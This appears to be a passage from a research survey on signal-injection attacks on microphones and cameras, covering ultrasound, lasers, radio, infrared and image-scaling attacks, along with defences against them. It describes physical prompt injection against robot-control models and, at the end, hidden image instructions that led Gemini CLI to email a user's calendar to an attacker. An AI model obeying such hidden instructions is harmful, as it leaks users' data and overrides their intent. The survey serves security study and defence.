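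The transmitter emits an inverted version of the attack's ultrasound so that the two waves cancel out at the microphone. Headphones do something similar with low-frequency noise, but ultrasound needs much more precise alignment because its waves are so short. At 40 kHz, one wave is less than 9 millimetres long. If the inverted wave is out of place by more than a sixth of that, about 1.4 millimetres, the sum is stronger than the original attack. The transmitter has to stay within this margin even though the attacker's position, the carrier frequency and the echoes in the room are unknown.

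Zhang, Ji and colleagues objected that the defence needs extra equipment and has to emit ultrasound all the time. They cited research linking prolonged exposure to ultrasound with headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and noted that it repels cats and dogs. These effects depend on the sound level, and a transmitter next to the microphone would need much less power than one that had to cover a room.

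### Comparing several microphones

Many phones and smart speakers have more than one microphone, and ultrasound reaches them unevenly. A sound wave bends easily round an object smaller than its wavelength. At 500 Hz the wavelength is almost 70 centimetres, so a voice reaches all sides of a smart speaker at about the same strength. At 25 kHz it is 1.4 centimetres, so the speaker casts an acoustic shadow and less of the sound reaches microphones on the far side. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs a voice, but over the width of a smart speaker this probably matters much less than the shadow.

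The microphones convert the ultrasound into speech only when it reaches them, so the recovered command keeps this unevenness. EarArray measures it by calculating each microphone's power between 50 Hz and 2 kHz in 0.4-second windows. It then computes the range and standard deviation of these values, and how similar the spectra are at the two microphones that differ most in power. A support vector machine uses these three results to classify the command. The microphone with the highest power also roughly indicates where the attacker is.

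Commercial devices did not let the researchers record every microphone separately, so they built their own devices. One prototype was a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. They played it commands from 25 volunteers and a speech synthesiser, both audibly and on ultrasonic carriers at 25, 32 and 40 kHz. The prototype classified about 99 per cent of them correctly. Distance made little difference up to 3 metres, where the attack became too weak to work. A phone-shaped prototype with three microphones was right at least 96.8 per cent of the time.

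Roy and colleagues had tried much the same idea three years earlier and rejected it. Differences in signal strength between microphones about 7 centimetres apart identified attacks reliably until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, because each beam filled in the other's shadow. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues also tested two sources, placed at equal distances, accuracy fell to 91.1 per cent and the share of attacks detected fell to 85.7 per cent. An obstacle in front of the attacker or walls near the device had little effect.

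The two-beam attack needs more equipment and careful placement, and EarArray still stopped most attempts, so the rejection in 2018 may have been too hasty. Microphone placement is a bigger concern. The smart speakers the team surveyed had all their microphones on the top surface, whereas the prototype had most of them around the side, where the shadow is deepest, so the 99 per cent figure does not carry over directly to an Amazon Echo.

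Roy and colleagues had also tried to detect the multiple loudspeakers that a silent long-range attack needs. They compared the directions of the incoming sound and could recognise sources more than 2 centimetres apart. The method worked consistently, but it could not detect a short-range attack from a single loudspeaker, and they dropped it.

### Learning what normal speech looks like

A detector trained on attacks may fail on a device or an attack absent from its training data. Even for ordinary spoofing, error rates vary widely between datasets. *Void* (2020) presents a system that distinguishes a live speaker from a loudspeaker, and describes it as resilient to inaudible commands. On replayed voice recordings, the system's equal error rate was 0.3 per cent with one dataset and 11.6 per cent with another. The equal error rate is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of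 attacks it misses equals the share of genuine commands it wrongly flags.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Normality is Enough*, describe NormDetect, a program trained only on genuine recordings, with no attack samples. It condenses a recording's spectrogram into short lists of numbers, replaces them with the most similar lists from a store built from normal speech, and rebuilds the spectrogram from the replacements. Normal speech comes out nearly unchanged. A command recovered from ultrasound contains patterns with no good match in the store, so its rebuilt spectrogram differs more from the original. NormDetect flags a recording when this difference is large.

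Li and colleagues tested the program on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. Given a random attack and a random genuine command, it rated the attack as more suspicious 99.48 per cent of the time (the area under the curve, or AUC, a standard measure for detectors). Its equal error rate, the point at which it misses attacks as often as it refuses genuine commands, was 2.23 per cent. That is a strong result across so many devices, but at that setting someone who gave an assistant 20 commands a day would still have one refused about every other day. A manufacturer could set the program to refuse fewer commands, but it would then miss more attacks. Any such detector can also mistake an unusual but harmless recording for an attack, because it measures only how far a recording differs from what it has learned.

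*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to lasers and radio interference, which can also put false sound into a microphone. Its program first checks for traces of the carrier. A low-pass filter's cutoff is gradual, so part of a powerful carrier can reach the converter, where aliasing moves it to a lower frequency. A 32 kHz carrier sampled 48,000 times a second appears at 48 − 32 = 16 kHz, as a straight line across the whole spectrogram. Speech never produces such a line, so the program can reject the recording at once.

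If there is no line, the program measures how disordered small patches of the spectrogram are. In the team's preliminary measurements, disorder averaged 0.08 for normal recordings and at least 0.36 for each type of attack. As in NormDetect, the program compares the pattern with stored patterns learned from normal speech, here 2,438 recordings from a public collection. None of these recordings were made on the devices to be protected.

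The researchers tested 16 phones, tablets, recorders and bare sensors, mostly with the source 15 centimetres away, and reported an average AUC of 98.8 per cent. They sampled the test recordings at only 16 kHz, so a line at 16 kHz could not appear in them. Detection therefore probably relied mostly on the measure of disorder.

### Ultrasound through solids, and a jammer in the phone

The attack through table tops had also improved by 2025. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier SurfingAttack did not account for a distortion called dispersion. In a thin plate such as a table top, the speed of a bending wave grows roughly with the square root of its frequency, so a component at 24 kHz travels about 15 per cent faster than one at 18 kHz. The components of a spoken command therefore arrive at different times, and the command smears more the further it travels.

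A component of frequency f travelling at speed v(f) over a distance L is delayed by L/v(f), which the attacker can correct for in advance. The equipment under the table estimates L from the sound of the phone being put down, which reaches several microphones at slightly different times. On a glass table, the average error was less than 2 centimetres for distances up to 60 centimetres. The speed also depends on the table's material and thickness in ways that are hard to calculate, so a neural network trained on recordings made through different materials supplies the rest of the correction. The system also imitates the owner's voice from a few seconds of speech to get past assistants that check who is talking.

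Across six phones, the median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8 per cent, compared with no more than 74 per cent for SurfingAttack. The median success rate for complete commands was above 82.8 per cent. The range also increased on every material tested.

| Table material | SUAD: distance at which half the commands work | SurfingAttack: same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 158 cm | 110 cm |
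| Glass | 145 cm | 95 cm |
| Plastic | 127 cm | 55 cm |
| Steel | 121 cm | 49 cm |
| Fibreboard (MDF) | 113 cm | 45 cm |

These distances span most of an ordinary desk. But the training recordings included the same materials as the tests, so a table made of a different material might reduce the success rate. The attacker also has to plant equipment under the table.

The defence in *SUAD* works against ultrasound from any direction, including through the air. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet interfering signal on an 18 kHz carrier. This signal disrupts an ultrasonic command when it mixes with the command in the microphone, but has no noticeable effect on ordinary speech.

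The squared term explains why. Let the attack be P · (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft), where P is the strength of its carrier, and let the phone play d(t) · cos(2πgt), with g at 18 kHz. After squaring and low-pass filtering, the microphone's output is

(B/2) · P² · (1 + m(t))² + B · P · (1 + m(t)) · d(t) · cos(2π(f − g)t) + (B/2) · d(t)²

The P² term contains the command. The product of P and d(t) is the interference, and its strength depends partly on the attacker's carrier. Without an attack, P is zero and only d(t)² remains, which is tiny because the phone plays d(t) quietly. The owner's voice reaches the recogniser through the microphone's linear response.

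Liu, Zhu and colleagues made d(t) a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed signal calculated to make a speech recogniser fail on many different inputs. Loud noise might also work, but a calculated signal can be much weaker. The calculation was difficult for two reasons.

An attack can start at any time, so the phone's interference and the command will not line up. A signal that spoils "Hi Siri" when both begin together might miss the important sounds if the command comes half a second later. The researchers therefore trained the signal on copies of each command shifted in time by random amounts. The shifts wrap around, so some copies start mid-phrase, as in "Siri Hi".

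The attacker's carrier frequency is also unknown. In the formula, the interference is centred around f − g, so its position in the spectrum changes with the carrier. The researchers put every training command on several carriers and simulated how the microphone would mix each one with the interference. They then adjusted d(t) in small steps, keeping its peak within a fixed limit, until the recogniser got more than 70 per cent of the characters wrong.

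In tests from 50 centimetres, the defensive signal blocked over 98 per cent of attempts to wake an assistant with SurfingAttack, DolphinAttack or SUAD's own attack. Delays between the defensive and attack signals made little difference. Audible wake words, played 100 times under each attack, continued to work. Unlike the detectors, this defence does not have to refuse any commands, so a mistake does not stop the owner's command from working.

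The results for different carriers are harder to explain. For an attack at 40 kHz, the formula gives interference at around 22 kHz, far above the frequencies a speech recogniser uses. Yet Liu, Zhu and colleagues report success above 98 per cent at every carrier frequency they tried, with slightly better results at higher ones. Distortions beyond the squared term could be responsible, but they do not include any in their explanation. An independent test with carriers near 40 kHz, which earlier attacks used, would be valuable.

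They did not test the jammer against an attacker who knows about it. By the formula, doubling P quadruples the command but only doubles the interference, so a stronger or closer source should overpower a jammer of fixed loudness. An attacker could also record the interfering signal, which repeats, and design a command that survives it. Among the defences described here, EarArray and Roy's traces have the most informative evidence on adaptive attacks. EarArray's developers measured how many two-beam attacks got past it. Roy's traces withstood their inventors' attempts to defeat them, but apparently not those of He and colleagues.

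### Why installed devices remain exposed

Newer phones are still vulnerable to ultrasonic commands. *SUAD* reports attacks on phones including the Samsung S24 and Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes an attack through the air that uses materials structured to shape sound. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average against five assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Its range was 8.85 metres, about five times DolphinAttack's longest.

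Software updates can add defenses to old devices, but independent developers cannot supply all of them. EarArray needs the separate signal from each microphone. Phones and speakers provide these signals to their built-in assistants but, in the team's experience, not to other apps, so manufacturers would have to install EarArray. Cheap devices with one microphone could not use it.

Other detectors depend on high-frequency traces that the device may already have removed. In the *MicGuard* experiments, the carrier left a visible line on an iPhone XR and two recording microphones but not on an iPhone 6s. Whether the line appears depends on the low-pass filter and the power of the attack. A better filter can make detection harder because it removes the line but leaves the command. Resampling to 16 kHz for a speech model then removes anything above 8 kHz that the filter missed. A detector that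 needs those frequencies has to run on the device before resampling, so a company that receives only the resampled recording cannot run it on its servers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that a detector's warning may appear only after the assistant has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone in response also stops the owner from using the assistant. An attacker who only wanted to disable the assistant could therefore trigger the alarm on purpose.

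Manufacturers also cannot treat all inaudible sound as an attack. Roy and colleagues cite research projects that use near-ultrasound to locate phones indoors, recognise hand gestures, synchronise televisions and detect sleep apnoea without touching the patient. Other systems, including one by members of the EarArray team, send data to phones on ultrasonic carriers and rely on the microphone's nonlinearity to recover it, as the attacks do. A detector that responds to any ultrasonic carrier would flag these transmissions too. Jamming could disrupt legitimate uses even when no attack is under way, and *SUAD*'s 18 kHz signal is in the near-ultrasonic range that many of them use.

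## Light, radio waves and vibration as inputs to microphones and cameras, 2013 to 2026

Microphones and cameras respond to energy they were not designed to measure. A radio wave creates a voltage in a microphone's wiring, a laser beam can register as speech, and a loud tone can blur a camera's picture. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen call an attack coarse if it only spoils the sensor's input and fine-grained if it inserts a chosen message. Researchers have inserted speech into microphones by radio and by laser, but much of the work on cameras shows only that an attack can spoil the picture.

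### Radio waves in a microphone's wiring

Any piece of wire can act as an antenna. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) used this effect to put false sound into consumer devices with microphones. A microphone produces only about a thousandth of a volt before amplification, so even a weak radio signal can drown out the real sound. Digital circuits work at a volt or more, so the same interference rarely affects them.

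An attacker has to send speech on a high-frequency radio carrier because a wire picks up radio waves best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. That length is 75 kilometres at 1 kHz, a frequency within the range of speech, but 7.5 centimetres at 1 gigahertz (a billion cycles a second). Something in the device then has to recover the speech from the carrier, and the amplifier can do this through the same squared term that recovers speech from ultrasound.

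The converter that samples the voltage can also recover the speech, with no nonlinearity at all. Suppose the carrier's frequency is exactly N times the sampling rate R, where N is a whole number. If m(t) is the speech, sample number n is

m(n/R) · cos(2π · N · R · n/R) = m(n/R) · cos(2πNn) = m(n/R)

Every sample falls at the same point in the carrier's cycle, so the carrier aliases to a false frequency of zero, leaving only the speech.

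The team used a transmitter of less than 100 milliwatts to inject tones, telephone dialling signals, speech and music from 1 to 2 metres away. In 2015, Kasmi and Lopes Esteves extended the approach to send voice commands to smartphones, using the cable of plugged-in headphones as the antenna. Later teams sent signals through power lines and wireless chargers, which give the interference a more direct path into the phone.

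A metal shield weakens the radio wave before it reaches the wiring. A filter can remove the carrier before the amplifier demodulates it. A circuit that subtracts the voltages on two neighbouring wires cancels interference common to both. Foo Kune and colleagues found that such measures weakened the false signals but did not eliminate them.

Their tests on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators give some idea of what filtering achieves. These devices already block high frequencies, so the attacker had to transmit at the frequencies of the heart's signals, where wires make poor antennas. That took about 10 watts, a hundred times the power used against microphones. The attack worked from 1 to 2 metres away in air, but only from less than 5 centimetres when the team put the device and its leads in salt water to imitate a body.

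### Speaking to a microphone with light

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, showed that microphones respond to changes in the brightness of a laser as if they were sound. The attacker makes the laser's power follow the waveform of a spoken command:

P(t) = P₀ · (1 + m(t))

The steady part, P₀, makes no sound, and the microphone's output follows m(t). In the team's measurements, the output rose in proportion to the variation in the light, and the microphone responded across the whole audible range. Because the attack doesn't depend on squaring the signal, it should leave little of the residue that Roy and colleagues used to detect ultrasonic commands.

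To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed a fine beam at its parts. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip that turns the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light creates a current in the chip's transistors, and less than 0.1 milliwatts overloaded it. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, that signal vanished, but the beam still produced sound when it hit the membrane. They suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate, an effect Alexander Graham Bell reported in other materials in 1880. An attack through the sound inlet probably uses both effects.

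The team tested 17 speakers, phones and other devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised each of four commands three times in a row. All 17 devices were vulnerable at close range, though the power needed varied more than a hundredfold. A 5-milliwatt laser beam focused through a telephoto lens controlled two speakers from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. Five milliwatts is the US limit for a consumer laser pointer. For safety, the team ran the 60-milliwatt tests in a 50-metre corridor.

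| Device | Least power needed at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | 110 m or more | 50 m or more |
| Echo Plus (first generation) | 2.4 mW | 110 m or more | 50 m or more |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | 50 m or more |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPad (sixth generation) | 27 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
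| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

The attack's success rate fell sharply over a few metres. The Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands from 20 metres, 27 of 40 from 25 metres and none from 27 metres.

Sugawara and colleagues reported a range of about 7.6 metres in open space for the best earlier ultrasonic attack. A laser reaches much further because a focused beam spreads much less than sound, and it can also pass through windows. The team sent commands from a bell tower to a Google Home 75 metres away, behind closed double glazing, using 5 milliwatts of laser power. This test was more realistic than the one in the corridor, where the microphones faced the beam.

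Devices had few safeguards against a command once the microphone had picked it up. Smart speakers would unlock doors in response to an unfamiliar voice. Phones checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word, and on all four phones and tablets tested, one of 18 off-the-shelf synthetic voices matched the owner's well enough to pass. A smart lock required a PIN but did not limit wrong guesses, so an attacker using a synthetic voice could have tried every four-digit code in 36 hours.

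The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, so a phone in someone's hand is a poor target. The owner might also notice the spot of light. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, and the team used one successfully on a Google Home, but only from about 30 centimetres. They did not try longer distances because of the risk to people's eyes, so a long-range invisible attack is plausible but untested.

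Light travels in straight lines and sound bends round corners, so a manufacturer can block the attack by placing a barrier between the sound inlet and the microphone's working parts, provided it is opaque to infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. Existing devices could instead compare the signals from their microphones, because a narrow beam reaches only one of them. That is a much clearer sign of an attack than the uneven levels that ultrasound produces, yet none of the tested devices refused such a command. An attacker might get round this check with a wider beam. Sugawara and colleagues controlled a Google Home from 10 metres with a 1-watt beam that covered the whole device, including all its microphones.

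Software can also look for traces of the laser in the recording, as *MicGuard* does. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes another detector of this kind.

### Infrared light in front of a camera

A camera without an infrared-blocking filter records near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most of the research on this attack route concerns traffic signs. In 2024, Sato and colleagues reflected an infrared laser off signs to mislead the programs that recognise them.

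*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that uses persistence of vision, in which fast-moving lights seem to form a solid picture. To test the obvious defence, an infrared filter, the researchers photographed the display with and without one, using the same image sensor. The attack fooled two sign classifiers every time when there was no filter. The filter removed the display from the picture, and both classifiers then identified every sign correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent.

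An infrared-blocking filter is a nearly complete defence for a camera used only by day, but a camera also used in the dark may need the infrared light that the filter removes. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) raises the same objection and reports on an alternative, covering the signs with infrared-absorbing film, which made them considerably harder to recognise in ordinary daylight. Some filters also let some infrared through. Sugawara and colleagues aimed their infrared laser using an ordinary smartphone camera, on which the spot was faintly visible.

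An infrared display can draw shapes, so in principle an attacker could use it to write text into a camera's image as well as to spoil the image. But a sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs, and making it choose the wrong one is much easier than getting a readable sentence into the picture.

### Flicker that only the camera records

Most consumer cameras expose a picture row by row, a method called a rolling shutter. A light that flickers too fast for people to notice may be on while one row is collecting light and off while a later row is. If the camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds and the light flickers 1,000 times a second, the picture shows stripes that repeat about every 33 rows. If red, green and blue lights flicker separately, the stripes are coloured.

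Each row adds up the light that arrives during its exposure. If the exposure lasts a whole number of flicker cycles, every row collects the same amount and the stripes vanish. The attack therefore works best with short exposures. Cameras use those mostly in bright surroundings, where other light tends to drown out the attacker's lamp.

In *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), researchers flickered the light falling on an object to make a classifier assign it to a category they chose. They could change the category by changing the flicker, without touching the object. They expected the attack to suit dim or controlled indoor lighting, where a hacked light bulb, for instance, could help someone evade a smart camera. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) describes a version that shines the light straight into the lens.

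*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reports a similar attack on seven cameras, which made object detection significantly worse. The attack was harder to spot than blinding the camera because it distorted the picture less. An attacker could usually work out the necessary timing from the camera's published specifications. Changing the exposure time or row timing at random would stop the attacker from controlling where the stripes land, but the stripes could still spoil pictures. Exposing all the rows at once would prevent the stripes, but it requires a different sensor.

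### Radio interference in a camera

Radio interference can alter a camera's image without a clear view of the lens, but how much an attacker can control depends on the type of sensor. A charge-coupled device (CCD), common in scientific and industrial cameras, passes the charge from many pixels through a shared output in sequence. Interference that adds a voltage at the right moment changes one particular pixel, so an attacker with enough control can insert content into the image. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) demonstrated control of brightness down to single pixels and used it against a barcode scanner.

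The researchers tried the same attack on two CMOS sensors, the type most phones and robots use, to check that the CCD's architecture made it possible. Interference can instead corrupt a CMOS sensor's data on its way to the processor, and the receiver then discards damaged lines. Neighbouring lines carry different colours, so once a line is missing, the processor may read the following ones as the wrong colours. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) contrasts these false colours with the complete false objects that an attacker can add to a CCD picture. False colours could still cause a car to misread a traffic light.

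A shield around the sensor and its data cable protects both types. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes a way to detect the interference rather than block it.

### Sound that blurs a picture

Many cameras use motion sensors to compensate for shaking hands or a bumpy road. These sensors measure the movement of tiny weights, and sound at the right frequency makes the weights resonate. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used ultrasound to make a stationary camera's stabiliser correct for movement that was not happening, which blurred the picture.

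The vibration goes back and forth, so on average it should look like no movement at all. But the sensor's converter samples it, and at a suitable frequency aliasing turns the rapid vibration into a steady false reading. The size of the blur follows from ordinary mechanics. A false acceleration a during an exposure of T seconds makes the stabiliser shift the camera's view by ½ · a · T². For an object at distance u and a lens of focal length f, the image moves by

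(f/u) · ½ · a · T²

A false rotation of ω radians per second turns the picture through an angle of ω · T during an exposure of T seconds. At 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the angle is 0.01 radians, which smears a point 600 pixels from the centre across 6 pixels.

The team searched for blurs that would make an object detector miss an object, detect one that was not there, or misidentify one. In simulations with five detectors, they could hide any object every time. Making a chosen object appear succeeded much less often, on average 17 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the detector and the set of pictures.

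They then fixed a Samsung S20 phone in a car, put an ultrasonic loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it, and drove around a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. A detector later analysed 1,800 frames of the phone's video. On average, the attack hid the chosen object in 98.3 per cent of frames, created a false one in 43.7 per cent and altered one in 43.1 per cent. Success rates varied widely around these averages. The attack made the detector identify a car as a bus in 81.4 per cent of frames, but a traffic light as a person in only 15 per cent.

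Sound can reliably spoil a picture, but it offers only rough control over what appears instead, because a blur can only rearrange what is already in the scene. Ji and colleagues did not attack the built-in camera of a self-driving car. In a separate test, a 10-watt source produced the same false rotation from up to 1.1 metres, too short a range for a roadside attack. A later article by members of the team, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, adds two programs that detect road lanes.

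Sound-absorbing material around the motion sensor would weaken the attack, and a low-pass filter before the converter would prevent the aliasing. Ji and colleagues also suggest using a microphone to detect the attack. Software could correct blur using the picture alone, so false motion readings would not affect the correction. A vehicle could compare its camera images with readings from radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), so an attacker would have to fool several sensors at once.

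### Tests on robot-control models

Nearly all these camera experiments used programs that classify or locate objects. Few tests have used models that also process language. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 attacks on robots and similar agents. Half of them target perception, but the survey singles out only *Phantom Menace* as directly addressing physical attacks on the sensors of robot-control models. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), uses the same work as its example of such attacks.

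*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The researchers simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, then tried them on a real robot arm with two cameras. A speech recogniser turned spoken instructions into text for the model. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, ten times under each condition.

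| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser flicker (coloured stripes) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Radio interference, false colours | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Radio interference, cut-up picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound, blurred picture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
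| Noise drowning out the instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False words added to the instruction | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 9 successes from 10, but the fall from 10 to 0 is clear. During the attacks the arm dropped objects, collided with things or picked up the wrong item. Lu and colleagues report close agreement between the real tests and their simulations, but the results in the table don't support this for the camera attacks. Under the strongest simulated laser stripes, pi0-fast still completed between 51 and 94 per cent of tasks, depending on the type, whereas with the real laser it completed none. The simulated and real tasks differed, and real interference may be harsher than simulated interference. Either way, a model that withstands simulated attacks may still fail against real ones.

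The camera attacks only spoiled the input, and the experiment counted whether the robot finished its task, not whether it did something the attacker had chosen. In the last row of the table, the attacker instead used ultrasound or a laser to add spoken words telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. The robot would fail the task whether it followed these words or was merely confused by them, so the count alone can't distinguish the two. But the false words evidently did more than drown out the original instruction. In one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with no instruction at all, because the scene made the task obvious, but it never succeeded when the false words were added.

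The two pi0 models largely ignored the added words. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because the models had memorised which actions go with which scenes. A model that follows spoken instructions more closely would be more useful but also more exposed to this attack.

As a defence, the team retrained the models with simulated camera attacks in part of the data. For OpenVLA, the success rate under moderate simulated blur rose from almost zero to between 8 and 67 per cent, depending on the type of task, while success on undisturbed tasks fell by about 3 percentage points. Retraining barely helped against projected images. The tests used the same six kinds of attack as the training, so they do not show how the models would perform against a new kind.

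Other recent work on such models uses signals that people can see. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, disrupted robot-control models with carefully chosen lighting. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers placed printed instructions in a scene, and models followed them in more than 80 per cent of attempts. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the same problem in AI smart glasses. Models do obey text that a camera picks up, but it is still an open question whether an attacker could deliver that text invisibly, for instance with an infrared display in front of a camera without an infrared filter.

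A robot can also check its camera against sensors in its joints, which indicate where its arm should appear in the picture. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence based on this comparison. The researchers tested it against printed patches and an image of a second, false robot arm, which cut OpenVLA's success to between 1 and 7 per cent. They did not test it against lasers, radio interference or ultrasound. An attack that blurred or cut up the picture would probably distort the image of the arm enough for the check to detect it. The check would miss an attack that changed only how the objects on the table appeared, because the arm would still appear where the joint sensors indicate.

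## Instructions hidden in images, video and text files, 2019 to 2026

Sending a model a hidden message in a file is easier than getting it through a robot's camera, where the lens and lighting can interfere, because the file's contents arrive intact. The attacker only needs a difference between how software prepares the file for the model and how software displays it to a person. For example, a model's front end may shrink a picture that a browser shows at full size, pass on comments in a text file that the browser hides, or pick out one frame a second from a video that the browser plays in full.

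In most of these attacks, the model reads ordinary words that the person did not see. In others, a calculated, wordless pattern steers the model. A program that searches for suspicious sentences may find hidden words, but it cannot detect these patterns.

### How shrinking a picture can change what it shows

Image classifiers of the 2010s usually accepted pictures of only one small size, so software shrank larger ones first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed how to exploit this step in an attack. *Decamouflage* (2020), which proposes a way to detect such attacks, gives the example of a photograph of a sheep that becomes a photograph of a wolf when shrunk.

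The simplest way to shrink a picture is the nearest-neighbour method, which copies some pixels and discards the rest. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512. It keeps one pixel from every 4-by-4 block, or 262,144 of about 4.2 million. An attacker can store a complete 512-by-512 picture in those pixels and leave the other fifteen in each block unchanged. The model then receives only the attacker's picture. This is aliasing, the same effect that turned the 17 kHz tone into a 1 kHz tone.

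A person looking at the full-size picture sees tiny scattered dots, which the eye blends with their surroundings. If a block is white (a value of 255) and its kept pixel is black (0), the average brightness of the block is

(15 · 255 + 0) / 16 ≈ 239

That is about 6 per cent darker than white. Letters made of such blocks look pale grey to a person, but the model receives them as solid black. A busy photograph would hide the letters better than a white page.

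More elaborate methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bilinear scaling normally uses two in each direction, and bicubic scaling uses four. If a method uses w pixels in each direction and shrinks the picture's width and height by a larger factor, k, only a fraction (w/k)² of the original pixels affects the result.

| Method | Pixels used when shrinking by 4 | Pixels used when shrinking by 8 |
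|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 of 16 | 1 of 64 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 4 of 16 | 4 of 64 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 16 of 16, with very unequal weights | 16 of 64 |
| Averaging over the whole block | 16 of 16 | 64 of 64 |

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this unequal treatment of pixels as the root cause of the attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) sets out two goals for an attacker who adds a change Δ to a source picture S to make the attack picture A = S + Δ. People must not be able to tell A from S, and the shrunken version of A must be close to a target picture T. Each pixel of the shrunken picture is a weighted sum of pixels in A, so it gives the attacker one equation to satisfy. When the picture shrinks by a factor of four in each dimension, there are 16 adjustable pixels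 for every equation, so the attacker has plenty of freedom to keep Δ inconspicuous.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that image-scaling attacks work regardless of the training data, features or type of model, because the picture changes when it is resized, before the model receives it. The attacker needs to know only how the software resizes pictures and to what size. Researchers first worried about classifiers and their training data, since someone checking the pictures at full size would not notice that some of them change when resized for training. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also describes the reverse, in which people see forbidden content and an automatic moderator receives something harmless.

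Anti-aliasing prevents the attack by using every original pixel to compute the small picture. When a program averages the whole block, an attacker who wants a black pixel in the small picture has to blacken all 16 pixels in the large one, which anyone can see. But averaging does not always erase the hidden picture completely. In the example above, the black letters reach the model at a value of 239 on a background of 255, as faint as they look to a person, and a model that can read very faint text might still read them.

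Software can also look for signs of the attack by shrinking a picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. A normal picture still resembles the original, whereas an attack picture turns into something else. This comparison is less informative when the attacker changes only part of the picture, and inserting a sentence into a photograph requires changing only a small part of it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* treats partial changes separately.

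### Scaling attacks on AI assistants

Modern multimodal models accept pictures of many sizes, but the products built around them often still shrink large ones. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that it had used this shrinking to give instructions to commercial assistants. The instructions became legible only in the smaller picture, where the model read them like any other text.

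The attack worked on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. The researchers did not need the models' parameters. They sent each system test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and worked out the system's resizing method from the resulting distortions.

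In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. The picture contained hidden instructions to use Zapier, a service that connects apps, and the assistant emailed the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's address. It did this without the user's confirmation because the Zapier connection approved every action automatically.

Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as the default configuration of the Zapier connection. According to AllMind's summary *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, however, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its own default configuration, because users have to override safety settings before the attack can work. That is a fair answer to the calendar theft, but it does not explain why the user and the model should see different pictures. The hidden text also got through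 on systems that had no link to Zapier.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product has to change a picture, it should show the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original instead. The researchers consider it even more important to require the user's approval before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action, which would also help against injections that don't involve scaling.

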